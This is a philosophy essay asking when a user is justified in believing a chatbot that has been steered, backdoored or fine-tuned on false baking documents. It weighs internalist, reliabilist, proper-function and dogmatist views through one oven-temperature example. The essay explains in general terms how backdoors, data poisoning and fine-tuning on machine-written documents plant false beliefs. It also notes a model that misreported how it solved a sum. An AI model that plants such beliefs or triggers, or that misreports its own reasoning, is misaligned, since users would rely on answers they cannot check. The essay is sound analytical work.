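# When Are Beliefs Formed from the Outputs of Manipulated or Unusually Trained AI Models Justified?

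## The question, and how a model comes to give an answer

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the standards for reasonable belief. Much of it concerns beliefs that people form by relying on a source, such as a witness, a book or a thermometer. Chatbots built on large language models are a recent addition to these sources, and people can alter them in ways that users can't see on the screen. An engineer can push a model's internal activity toward an answer while it runs (steering), plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger (a backdoor), or train the model further on chosen data (fine-tuning). The question is when a person is justified in believing such a model's answer. Philosophers developed their theories of justification for eyesight, witnesses and instruments, and the people who measure altered models mostly study other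 questions. Each application of the theories to these models is therefore an inference that may be wrong.

### Ana and the four chatbots

Ana wants to bake a cake and does not know how hot the oven should be. She can ask any of four chatbots. The first runs as its developer released it. The second is steered to favour the answer 350 °F. The third has a backdoor, but Ana's question does not contain the trigger. The fourth has been fine-tuned on documents that make false claims about baking. All four look the same to Ana, and she does not suspect that anyone has altered any of them.

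In the first version of the case, all four chatbots answer 350 °F (about 177 °C), which is the standard temperature. In the second version, the fine-tuned chatbot answers 450 °F (about 232 °C) and the other three still answer 350 °F. Suppose Ana asks only one chatbot and bases her belief on its answer alone. If she read all four answers in the second version, their disagreement would also be evidence, which would change her problem.

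The fourth chatbot is close to a real one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on machine-written documents that all treat 450 °F as the normal temperature for cakes. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), which reuses the model, lists other bad advice from the documents, including butter straight from the freezer and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Such a chatbot could still answer 350 °F, as it does in the first version, because this kind of training does not always affect all of a model's answers equally. When Slocum and colleagues implanted a false law of gravity, the model used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

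### Truth, justification and knowledge

Whether Ana's belief is true depends only on facts about cakes and ovens. Her belief is true in the first version whichever chatbot she asked, but false in the second if she asked the fine-tuned one.

Whether a belief is justified is a separate question from whether it is true. A justified belief is one that a person is epistemically entitled to hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes it roughly as a belief strongly connected to the goal of believing truly, through evidence, reasons or a process of belief formation that in some sense indicates truth. The connection need not be perfect. A cook who follows a misprint in an excellent cookbook may be justified in a false belief, while a cook who guesses right has a true belief without justification. So knowing that 450 °F is wrong and 350 °F is right is not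 enough to tell whether Ana was justified in believing either.

Knowledge requires more than either. One traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexamples persuaded most epistemologists that this is not enough. In a well-known similar case, which Alvin Goldman published in 1976, a man called Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and thinks "there's a barn". His belief is true and he has no reason for suspicion, so it seems justified. Still, many philosophers deny that he knows, because a glance in almost any other direction would have misled him. Ana's situation is a little like Henry's if she happens to pick the unaltered chatbot of the four. The cases differ, though, because Goldman's is about eyesight, and the false barns would have given Henry a false belief, whereas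 in the first version all of Ana's chatbots would have given her a true one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether knowledge requires justification. Some think that chicken-sexers, who accurately sort male from female chicks without any idea how they do it, have knowledge without justified belief. An argument that Ana knows the temperature would therefore not settle whether her belief is justified. Henry's case suggests that a belief can also be justified without being knowledge.

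### Having a ground and using it

Suppose the answer on Ana's screen is a good ground for believing that cakes bake at 350 °F, but she ignores it and settles on 350 because it is her house number. She has a justification for the belief, but she does not hold the belief because of it. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, give the usual terms for this distinction. A person has propositional justification when she has justification to believe something, whether or not she believes it, and doxastic justification when she justifiedly believes it. The question of whether Ana's actual belief is justified is about doxastic justification.

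The basing relation links a belief to its ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most accounts explain it causally, so that Ana bases her belief on the answer if reading the answer causes the belief in the right way. The words "in the right way" are meant to rule out cases like Alvin Plantinga's, in which someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't part of his reason for it. To exclude such cases, Ru Ye (2020) adds that the reason must cause the belief because the person takes the reason to support it. On Ye's account, Ana bases her belief on the chatbot's answer only if the answer causes the belief because she takes it to be a sign of the right temperature.

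Memory adds a second complication. A year later, Ana may remember "350" but not where she read it. Most people have forgotten how they learned most of what they know. Hardly anyone can recall how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, for example, yet they seem justified in believing it. Some philosophers conclude that the forgotten source is still the basis for the belief. Others think the belief now rests on something else, such as a feeling of confidence that has been reliable in the past. If the forgotten source is still the basis, Ana's belief is still based on the chatbot's answer even after she has forgotten that it came from the chatbot.

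### Internalism, externalism and defeat

Philosophers disagree about what justification can depend on. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is internal to the believer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, this means that if two people are internally exactly alike, the same things are justified for both. Accessibilists count as internal whatever a person can reach by reflection or introspection, while mentalists count her whole mental life, including any parts she cannot reach.

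Externalists deny the claim about duplicates because they hold that justification depends partly on facts the believer may not know, such as whether her source is reliable. The best-known version is process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A theory that requires Ana to have both good reasons from her own point of view and a reliable source is still externalist.

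"Internal" here always means internal to Ana. In this dispute, what happens inside the model is as external to her as the oven. If four Anas each asked a different chatbot in the first version and read the same words in reply, they could be internal duplicates, which is why the case separates the two camps.

A belief can also lose its justification. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), someone reaches for a bowl marked "sugar", tastes the coffee and finds that the bowl held salt. Their belief that it held sugar was justified until the first sip. Anything that removes or weakens justification in this way is a defeater, and there are two basic kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. Ana would have one if a pastry chef told her that cakes need 325 °F. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the source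 of the belief indicates the truth. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may well be red, but their looking red no longer supports the belief that they are. Learning that somebody had tampered with the chatbot would undercut Ana's belief in the same way, because it would give her a reason to doubt the chatbot without showing what the right temperature is.

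Either kind of defeater can be partial, and later information can cancel it, as when the visitor carries a widget into daylight and finds that it really is red. Some philosophers also use "defeater" for facts the believer is unaware of, such as the fake barns around Henry. Such a fact can keep a justified true belief from being knowledge, but it does not by itself make the belief unjustified. Tampering that Ana doesn't know about may be a defeater of this kind.

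### From training text to an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network: many simple computing units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next:

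P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over text and code, often trillions of words, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. If the recipes in that text mostly give 350 °F, the adjustments make "350" a likely continuation of a sentence about baking a cake, without anyone having to enter a rule. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. It might follow Ana's question with three more questions, as on an FAQ page. Developers therefore fine-tune it, first on example requests paired with suitable replies and then on replies that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless replies.

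The weights don't change after training ends, and every user's question runs through the same ones. The activations, the values that the units take as text passes through the layers, are different for each question. The word "cake" in Ana's question starts out as a generic vector, or list of numbers. Layer by layer, the network revises this vector based on the surrounding words, so the word ends up with different numbers for a cake in an oven than for a cake of soap. The company that runs the chatbot usually also puts its own text, the system prompt, before her question. The system prompt may set a role or a tone, and the network processes it together with the question.

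The software uses these probabilities to choose a token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the text and the network computes again, until the answer is complete. Suppose that, where the temperature belongs, "350" has a probability of 0.95, "325" has 0.04 and all other tokens together have 0.01. With sampling, about four in a hundred users asking the same model the same question would read 325 °F. The chatbot's reliability on this point depends on the whole distribution, but Ana sees only one draw from it.

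The three interventions affect this process at different points. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. While the network processes Ana's question, added software changes the activations, here by adding a vector to them at some layer, and the later layers compute from the changed values. Such changes can affect the output. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, a model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects after researchers erased information about grammatical number from its activations. Fine-tuning on false documents changes the weights before Ana types anything, so "450" may have become the likelier token for everyone who asks. A backdoor is usually in the weights too, often because someone placed misleading material in the training data (data poisoning), but its effect depends on whether the input contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the altered model answers Ana's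 question much as it would have before.

The method used to implant a false claim affects how firmly a model holds it. Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant their false claims through the system prompt, using the most effective of twenty persuasive prompts for each claim, and by editing the weights directly. The prompted models applied the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. The direct edits worked poorly throughout. Fine-tuning on documents had the most lasting effect, except where a claim flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

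### Every chatbot has been shaped

Somebody deliberately shaped the first chatbot's output too, so deliberate shaping alone doesn't explain Ana's difficulty with the last three. The first is "unaltered" only in the sense that nobody has interfered with it since its release.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the document it uses in training to set the model's values and conduct. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, state that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. They also concede that training is far from perfect, that a given version could have "harmful values or mistaken views", and that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on it. A developer's well-meant adjustment could therefore change answers it was not meant to affect. Very little of this shaping need appear in the system prompt. Willison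 (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the document at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

Machine-written training documents do not distinguish a manipulated model from an ordinary one either. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude uses the constitution to construct synthetic training data. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises an international scientific assessment, describes refinement after initial training as a growing focus of efforts to improve what models can do.

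A chatbot with no fine-tuning would be no use to Ana, because it would be a base model, which may not answer her at all. The technique used to train her fourth chatbot can implant true claims as well as false ones. In one test, Slocum and colleagues implanted twenty of each in a model. A fifth chatbot, fine-tuned in the same way on accurate documents about baking, might give Ana better advice than the unaltered one. If something is wrong with believing the fourth chatbot, the problem must be either what the training did to its answers about ovens or what Ana had reason to suspect.

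## Same answer, different models

When all four chatbots give the same answer, the four possible Anas are internal duplicates, so internalists must hold that she is equally justified whichever chatbot she asked. This follows from the definition of internalism, so it is not a reason to accept the view. The best-known reason to accept it comes from a thought experiment about a deceived thinker.

### The deceived thinker

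Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* describes two women, Norma and Vicki. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki floats in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer gives her exactly the same experiences. Nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false, and she cannot detect the deception. In older versions the deceiver is a demon, as in Descartes, who used one to ask how anyone can know about the external world. The new problem is whether Vicki's beliefs are justified, assuming that Norma has knowledge and Vicki does not. Stewart Cohen thought of it as a graduate student, published it with Keith Lehrer in 1983 and developed it in his own paper in 1984.

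Put in terms of Norma and Vicki, the argument in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* runs as follows:

1. Vicki's beliefs are no less justified than Norma's.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even though an unreliable process produced it.

Vicki's processes are unreliable by stipulation, so the argument depends on the claim that she is as justified as Norma. Most epistemologists who have discussed the case find this intuitive. Cohen defended it by arguing that justification is normative, and that someone whose belief fits her evidence isn't responsible for circumstances she could not have known about. Vicki also reasons as carefully as Norma, and anyone who calls her irrational should be able to identify the step where her reasoning goes wrong.

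This argument applies fairly easily to chatbots, although it wasn't written about them. Ana read the same words and thought about them in the same way whether she asked the fine-tuned chatbot or the unaltered one. The main difference from Vicki's case is scale. Vicki is wrong about nearly everything around her and cannot escape, while Ana is at worst wrong about an oven and could check a cookbook. Tyler Burge, whose view Graham discusses, does not think scale matters. He holds that if someone wanders into a place where fine dust distorts the light in a way she can't detect, her beliefs remain justified. Graham objects that this assumes the point in dispute, since a philosopher who thinks Vicki's beliefs are unjustified can think the same of the wanderer's. Still, anyone who thinks the wanderer's beliefs are justified has a reason to think Ana's are too.

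In the second version, one Ana reads 450 °F, so the two are no longer duplicates and internalism alone does not require the same verdict for both. But Ana started with no idea how hot the oven should be, so nothing in her mind makes 450 less believable than 350, and an internalist has no obvious reason to treat the two beliefs differently. If she were a professional baker, an internalist would have a reason, because what she already knew would count against 450.

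Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the four Anas are equally justified, not how justified they are. If nobody is entitled to believe a chatbot without checking, all four are unjustified.

### Process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives his reasoning. Perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning seem to produce justified beliefs, while wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation do not. The good processes produce mostly true beliefs, and Goldman made that the test of justification. He left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it must be well above half and need not be 100%. To deal with defeaters, he also required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief. Ana has no grounds for suspicion,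 so whether her belief is justified depends mainly on what share of the beliefs her process produces are true.

Suppose the unaltered chatbot gets 95 of every 100 baking questions right and the fine-tuned one gets 40 right. If Ana's process is believing the chatbot she asked, she is justified in believing the unaltered one but not the fine-tuned one. This holds even in the first version, where both answer 350 °F, because the fine-tuned one is then right largely by luck.

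This calculation counts the chatbot as part of the process that produced Ana's belief. Most reliabilists count only what happens in the believer's head, which is the same in all four cases. Ana reads a fluent answer to a simple question and believes it. How reliable that is depends on which chatbots she might have asked. If the steered and backdoored chatbots also get 95 answers in 100 right, and she is equally likely to ask any of the four, she will be right about 81 times in 100. The verdict on her belief is then the same in all four cases, as it is under internalism, but for a different reason.

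Sanford Goldberg has argued that whether a hearer's belief is justified also depends on the reliability of its source. In his example, an informant forms a belief by sight, in a way that falls just short of the reliability needed for justification, and tells someone who believes him. Goldberg holds that the hearer doesn't know what she was told. Her belief may be true and free of the kind of luck in Gettier's cases, so it must lack justification. She handled the informant's words properly, so the shortfall must come from the informant. The informant is a human with a belief of his own, and a chatbot may have no beliefs. But Ana also did her part properly, and if that isn't enough to justify the hearer's belief, it's hard to see why it should be enough to justify Ana's.

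Whether the steered chatbot counts as reliable depends on how one describes the process. The chatbot is right nearly every time someone asks about cakes. If the same vector also pushes it toward 350 °F when someone asks about bread or meringues, the chatbot will often be wrong about baking. The backdoored chatbot is reliable on inputs without the trigger but may be very unreliable on inputs with it. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem.

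### How reliabilists answer the demon

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. They usually grant that she is rational or blameless, and they think this is why people are inclined to call her justified. They can also accept Cohen's point that justification is normative, because a normative standard may depend on facts that a person does not know. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle does something she should not do, but nobody blames her. On this view, Ana has an excuse for believing the fine-tuned chatbot but is not justified. Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn go further, holding that only knowledge is justified belief. Ana's belief in 450 °F would then be unjustified just because it is false.

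Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is what she knows, so Vicki has less evidence than Norma. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* defends a milder view, on which evidence includes publicly known facts but is not limited to knowledge, so deceived people can often still have justified beliefs. Neither view does much to separate the four Anas. Unlike Vicki, who is wrong about what is in front of her, all four see their screens correctly and know that the chatbot answered 350 °F.

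In 1988 Goldman tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified only if the process behind it is reliable where the believer uses it. It is weakly justified if the process is unreliable there but the believer is blameless. Norma's beliefs can be strongly justified, while Vicki's are only weakly justified. BonJour objected that this misses the intuition that Vicki is at least as justified as Norma. One could loosen the definition so that every blameless belief is weakly justified, including Norma's, but that would also include the beliefs of a brainwashed person, who may be blameless too. As Robert Audi pointed out, Vicki's beliefs are better justified than the brainwashed person's. Ana's belief is better justified in the same way. If a hypnotist had made her believe that cakes bake at 450 °F, she would be as blameless as she is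 after reading it, but she would not have had an answer to base her belief on.

Another group of replies keeps Vicki's beliefs justified by measuring reliability somewhere other than in her vat. In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring it in "normal worlds", possible worlds where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so Vicki's beliefs are justified. He abandoned the idea two years later, partly because he could not say which general beliefs count, or whose. This problem is worse for chatbots, because people disagree about how accurate they are, and in 1986 hardly anyone had a view. He also gave a counterexample in which creatures in another world detect things by clairvoyance waves, much as we detect them by light. Their beliefs could surely be justified, although clairvoyance is not reliable in worlds that match our beliefs.

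Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña instead distinguish reliability in the believer's world from reliability in ours. Vicki's way of forming beliefs is unreliable in her world but reliable in ours, so in one sense we can truly call her justified. Graham objects that, on Sosa's version, Vicki would be wrong to call herself justified, and we would be wrong to call the clairvoyant creatures justified. Even if this reply works for Vicki, it can't show that Ana is justified, because the fine-tuned chatbot is in our world and its answers about baking are unreliable here. To count her belief as justified, a reliabilist would have to describe the process more broadly, for instance as believing chatbots in general.

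Goldman's 1979 paper also proposes measuring reliability only in environments that nobody has manipulated. Graham gives a simple reason to reject this proposal, though it at first seems to fit Ana's case. People manipulate their environment whenever they switch on a lamp, and they are still justified in believing what they see by its light. The proposal would also count against beliefs formed from the unaltered chatbot's answers, because the chatbot is useful as a result of deliberate training.

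### Norman and Truetemp

The demon problem concerns whether reliability is necessary for justification. In 1980, Laurence BonJour asked whether it is sufficient. He imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against the possibility of such a power or his having it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but no image or feeling comes with it. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified even though it comes from a reliable process, and many people agree.

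In Lehrer's 1990 example, a surgeon implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp without telling him. The device measures the temperature and causes him to form accurate beliefs about it. Truetemp finds himself thinking, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he thinks so.

Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief starts out justified but something defeats it. He later explained people's judgments about Norman by proposing that they keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance sounds like extrasensory perception, which is on most people's bad list. Jack Lyons adds that a belief that does not rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as vision does. Norman's power fails this requirement if it came from radioactive waste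 or a surgeon's prank, and so does Truetemp's implant.

### When the device is in the source

All these examples put the strange device inside the believer. Suppose the surgeon had instead hung it on Truetemp's wall with a display on the front, and Truetemp read "104" and believed it. Few people would call this belief unjustified just because he couldn't explain how the device works, since most people can't explain how their thermometers work either. He could now say where he got the belief, draw on what he knows about wall thermometers, and notice if the display read 104 while it was snowing outside.

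The device's location matters because of what it allows him to know. If the device were an unlabelled box of a kind he had never seen, displaying a number, he would be almost as badly off as before, because even if the number were accurate, he would have no reason to think it was the temperature.

Ana is in a better position than Norman and Truetemp. She knows that she is reading a chatbot's answer, and she presumably has some idea of how well chatbots answer simple questions. But she does not know about the vector that pushes the steered chatbot toward 350 °F. This makes her more like someone who reads a familiar thermometer after it was secretly adjusted by a stranger, who happened to adjust it well. An internalist can say that her general grounds for trusting the chatbot are unaffected. The cases of Norman and Truetemp therefore give little reason to deny that she is justified in the first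 version. They do suggest that the chatbot's accuracy would not be enough to justify her belief if she had no grounds for trusting it.

### Proper function and the design plan

Alvin Plantinga's theory handles the implant differently, in terms of warrant, which is whatever turns true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. In his 1993 account, a belief has warrant if the believer's faculties are working properly, in the kind of environment they were designed for, according to a design plan that is aimed at true belief and likely to achieve it. The device in Truetemp's head is accurate, but it isn't part of the design plan for his faculties, so the beliefs it causes lack warrant. Some philosophers distinguish warrant from justification, but Graham uses the words interchangeably, and the theories are rival explanations of the same cases.

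Graham's own version needs no designer. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why hearts exist, so pumping is the heart's function. More generally, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that helps explain why it exists now. Graham thinks the function of human perception is to reliably produce true beliefs, and he calls the conditions in which it acquired that function normal. He then distinguishes grades of warrant. The lowest requires only that perception is working normally, so Vicki has it. The next also requires normal conditions, and Vicki's are not normal, so she lacks it. A higher grade also requires that the belief is true as a result, and a still higher one requires that it could not easily have been false. On this scheme, people who call Vicki justified and people who deny it can both be right, because they can be talking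 about different grades.

Ana's eyesight and reasoning work normally with every chatbot. If only her faculties count, the theory cannot distinguish the four cases by how well she functions. If the chatbot's functioning also counts, the theory needs an account of whose plan the chatbot should follow.

The developer is the obvious candidate. A developer who trains a chatbot to favour honest and helpful replies has a plan that aims at truth, at least in part, and the fine-tuned chatbot departs from that plan when it answers 450 °F. The answer fulfils the fine-tuner's plan, but it has no warrant under that plan either, because the plan did not aim at true answers about cakes. So for this chatbot, it makes no difference which plan we choose.

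When a watchmaker corrects a watch that runs slow, its accuracy afterwards is no accident, even though the factory had no part in it. The same seems true of the fifth chatbot, which someone fine-tuned on accurate documents about baking. Its new accuracy would be accidental if only the developer's plan counted, so a later plan should be able to replace an earlier one. The verdict on the steered chatbot then depends on why the engineer chose 350 °F. Her plan aimed at truth, at least about cakes, if she looked the temperature up and wanted the chatbot to be right, but not if she was testing whether she could make it favour any number at all.

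In the backdoor case, the developer's plan and the attacker's plan lead to the same answer to Ana's question. The developer wanted a correct answer. The attacker wanted the chatbot to behave normally without the trigger, perhaps to avoid notice, which has nothing to do with truth. But the answer still comes from the developer's training, which the attacker left in place for questions like Ana's, so it is reasonable to judge the answer by the developer's plan.

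Graham's version avoids the question of intentions but creates another problem. He allows that trial-and-error learning can create functions because it preserves whatever had useful effects. Training a model is a little like that, though his examples are living things. Training preserves the weights that predict text well and produce replies that people rank highly. Both overlap with giving true answers but are not the same, so even the unaltered chatbot might lack the function of giving true answers. In the fine-tuned one, the weights that favour "450" exist because they predicted the false documents, so producing "450" would be part of its function. The theory works better for hearts and eyes than for models, unless it can explain why truth should be the standard for a system that training selected for something else.

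### Hila and Schneider on chatbots

Two philosophers have applied theories of justification to chatbots. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models come close to meeting a reliabilist standard but do not meet an internalist one. Someone who understands a proof of Pythagoras's theorem can see why the theorem is true. Hila thinks a model has no such access to the reasons behind its output, and at best reliably transmits what people have already worked out. In Hila's view, people should understand the reasons in their own fields and keep evaluating the reliability of their sources elsewhere, but they need not understand everything they believe. Commuters, for example, rely on engineering standards when they cross a bridge, and nobody could check every such standard.

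Much of this concerns whether the model meets the standards, not whether Ana does. Her internal grounds are in her own mind, and she could have good reasons for trusting a model that has no reasons of its own. Another part of Hila's account fits the fine-tuned chatbot better. A model is only as good as the quality of its training data, and one trained on inaccurate material will reproduce the errors without reflection, so the fine-tuned chatbot is a poor transmitter for Ana's question. Hila would also expect Ana to have thought about how reliable her source was, and this applies equally to all four.

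In *Chatbot Epistemology*, Schneider is more pessimistic and concludes that chatbots currently satisfy neither standard. She argues that they fail the reliabilist one because they make things up and their workings are opaque. Making things up is relevant to reliability, but how much it matters depends on how often a given chatbot does it on a given subject. Schneider mainly discusses the models available in August 2024 and agrees that the verdict should depend on the system. Opacity is a weaker reason. As she herself explains, a reliabilist can count your belief about the cup in your hand as justified even if you don't know how your visual system works. Opacity makes it harder to find out whether a chatbot is reliable, but it doesn't by itself make the chatbot's answers less accurate.

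For the internalist standard, Schneider adopts four conditions that Steven Gubka suggested to her. The user must be able to tell how the system generated the output, where its "reasons" came from, that it was secure from tampering, and how to trace the fault when an answer is wrong. Failing that, the user must be confident in experts who can tell. Ordinary users cannot meet these conditions, and Schneider doubts that experts can do much better. She cites work in which Anthropic's researchers traced how a model solved a simple sum and found that it had not used the steps it gave when asked.

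Schneider sets aside chatbots that others have altered from the standard release, so her conclusion doesn't cover Ana's last three. But the condition about tampering applies to all four, because Ana can't tell that the unaltered chatbot is unaltered. By this standard, she isn't justified in believing the answer from any of them. This is stricter than what most internalists require. They want a person to have access to her own grounds, which for Ana are the answer and what she knows about chatbots, but they don't usually require her to know how the source works. For example, few people could say how their cookbook's author arrived at 350 °F, or rule out that somebody at the printer's changed it.

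Schneider's other argument is more useful here. She points out that earlier evidence of a model's reliability does not automatically apply to a new version with different parameters, even if the name stays the same. She calls this the challenge of diachronic justification, and it applies directly to the fine-tuned chatbot, whose predecessor may have had an excellent record on baking. Steering does not change the parameters, so her wording does not cover it, but a record from before the steering began is no better evidence of what the chatbot does afterwards.

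### The verdicts

The table applies these theories to Ana's belief about the oven. Most entries are inferences, because the theories mainly concern people's own faculties or, in Schneider's case, unaltered chatbots. The verdicts on the fine-tuned chatbot are the same whether it answers 350 °F or 450 °F, since none of these theories makes justification depend on whether that one answer is true.

| Standard | Unaltered | Steered toward 350 °F | Backdoored, no trigger | Fine-tuned on false documents |
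|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalism, if the answer and Ana's background knowledge are good enough grounds | Justified | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Schneider's four conditions | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Process reliabilism, counting only Ana's head | Justified if the chatbots she might ask are mostly accurate | Same | Same | Same |
| Process reliabilism, counting the chatbot | Justified if it is accurate about baking | Justified if the process covers only cakes; doubtful if it covers all baking | Justified if the process covers only inputs without the trigger | Not justified |
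| Blamelessness | Blameless | Blameless | Blameless | Blameless |
| Proper function, developer's plan | Warranted if the plan aims at truth and succeeds | Not warranted | Warranted on the same terms as the unaltered chatbot | Not warranted |
| Proper function, allowing later plans | As above | Warranted only if the engineer aimed at accuracy and achieved it | As above, because the developer's training still produces the answer | Not warranted |
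| Hila's combined standards | Met only if Ana has evaluated her source and it is reliable | Same | Same | Not met, because the source is unreliable about baking |

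## Comparison with perception

Ana has never checked how reliable her chatbot is, and Hila would hold that against her. But Ana has never checked her eyesight either, and few people think she needs an eye test before she is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table. Many philosophers hold that perception justifies beliefs without prior proof that it is reliable. If a chatbot's answer could do the same, Ana would not need to know anything about the chatbot's record. However, some philosophers argue that an experience with a bad history justifies less than it seems to, even if the perceiver cannot discover that history. The fine-tuned chatbot's answer also has a bad history, which Ana cannot see from the screen.

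### Justification without prior proof

In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) defends dogmatism, the view that a person has immediate, prima facie justification for believing that things are a certain way merely by having a perceptual experience in which they seem that way. "Immediate" means that this justification does not rest on her justification for believing anything else, and it implies nothing about how strong the justification is. "Prima facie" means that ordinary evidence can defeat the justification, and that if nothing does, she is simply justified. For example, if a message that she was a brain in a vat scrolled across the bottom of her field of view, she would need some reason to dismiss it before she could go on believing her eyes.

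Pryor is arguing against a sceptic who thinks that perception cannot justify anything until you have an independent reason to believe that no demon is deceiving you. If perceptual justification is immediate, you need no such reason. Pryor starts from what people find natural to say. When people are asked what justifies their belief that there are hands in front of them, they answer that they can see the hands, not that such experiences have usually been accurate. They may be unable to defend the belief against the sceptic, but they can be justified without being able to prove that they are. Robert Audi compares them to a child who has a good character but could not defend it against an accuser. Reliability plays no part in this argument. Pryor thinks that experience would justify beliefs however unreliable it was, so he has to count Vicki, in her vat, as justified.

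Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism is broader because it covers what seems true through memory, intuition and introspection as well as through the senses. In his 2007 formulation, which he repeats in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, if it seems to a person that P and she has no defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing P. Seeming differs from believing, since a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who has felt that it is straight.

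In one of his arguments, Huemer supposes that justification depends on something hidden from the believer. Two claims could then seem equally true to her, and equally well supported, although she was justified in believing only one of them. She could give no reason for believing that one and refusing to believe the other, and Huemer thinks doing so would be irrational. Ana could face the same problem if she asked the unaltered chatbot about cakes and the fine-tuned one about biscuits. Anyone who thinks she should believe only the first answer has to accept that she could not explain why.

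Critics such as BonJour reply that a person also needs some reason to think that the way things seem is a reliable guide to the truth. Kriegel similarly argues in *The Limits of Experience* that perceptual beliefs get their justification partly from justified background beliefs about what experiences indicate. Huemer answers that if every source needs a reason to trust it, that reason will need another, and so on without end.

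Peter Markie's walnut tree example is a harder case for Huemer. A brain malfunction suddenly makes it seem to someone looking at the tree that it was planted on 24 April 1914. Huemer accepts that this would give her some justification for believing the date if she had no defeaters. But he points out that any normal adult has a defeater, because she knows that people cannot tell when a tree was planted by looking at it.

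### Jill and the angry face

The walnut case involves a random fault, but *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (Siegel, 2011) describes a case in which the fault comes from the perceiver's own belief. Jill believes, without justification, that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, the belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes this as confirmation. She is unaware that her belief affected what she saw. If dogmatism is right and she has no defeater, her experience gives her justification for the same belief that produced it.

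Siegel compares experiences shaped by a prior belief to a gossip circle. Jill tells Jack something, Jack forgets who told him, and soon afterwards he tells it to Jill. It would be silly for her to think his report adds much support. Looking is supposed to let people check their beliefs against the world, but someone whose belief shapes what they see is only checking that belief against itself.

Philosophers call this kind of influence cognitive penetration. Psychologists have not settled how often it happens, but the argument does not depend on the answer, because dogmatism is meant to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. The influence is not always bad. A radiologist's training may let her see a tumour in an X-ray that other people would miss. Critics of dogmatism therefore have to explain why Jill's experience is worse than the radiologist's.

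Pryor had considered this kind of influence and thought it harmless. He points out that sunglasses affect how things look without justifying the wearer's beliefs about what she sees, and says that background beliefs may affect experience in the same way. On his view, what an experience justifies is a separate question from how the person came to have it. Siegel agrees that the influence need not make Jill's earlier belief part of her evidence, but thinks it can still take away justification that the experience would otherwise have provided.

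A dogmatist could look for a defeater. Seeing just what she expected doesn't give Jill one, because people who walk into a classroom expecting chairs also see what they expected, and they are surely justified in believing that the chairs are there. A sign that Jill's belief has shaped her experience could be a defeater, but only if she is in a position to notice it, and Siegel describes a version in which she has forgotten that she ever thought Jack was angry. The dogmatist could still say that the influence itself is a defeater, whether or not Jill can know of it. But then justification would depend on an experience's history, which dogmatists wanted to leave out.

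In *Inferentialism and Cognitive Penetration of Perception*, Lyons discusses a version of another of Markie's cases, one that involves no circle. Two prospectors look at a lump of gold, and it looks like gold to both of them. Gus sees it as gold because he is an expert, while Virgil, a novice, sees it as gold because he wants it to be. Both beliefs are true, but Virgil's seems unjustified. Markie's explanation is that such an experience justifies a belief only if it comes from the perceiver's know-how, which Gus has and Virgil lacks. Virgil is in some ways like Ana when the fine-tuned chatbot answers 350 °F, since both get a right answer in a way that often gives wrong ones.

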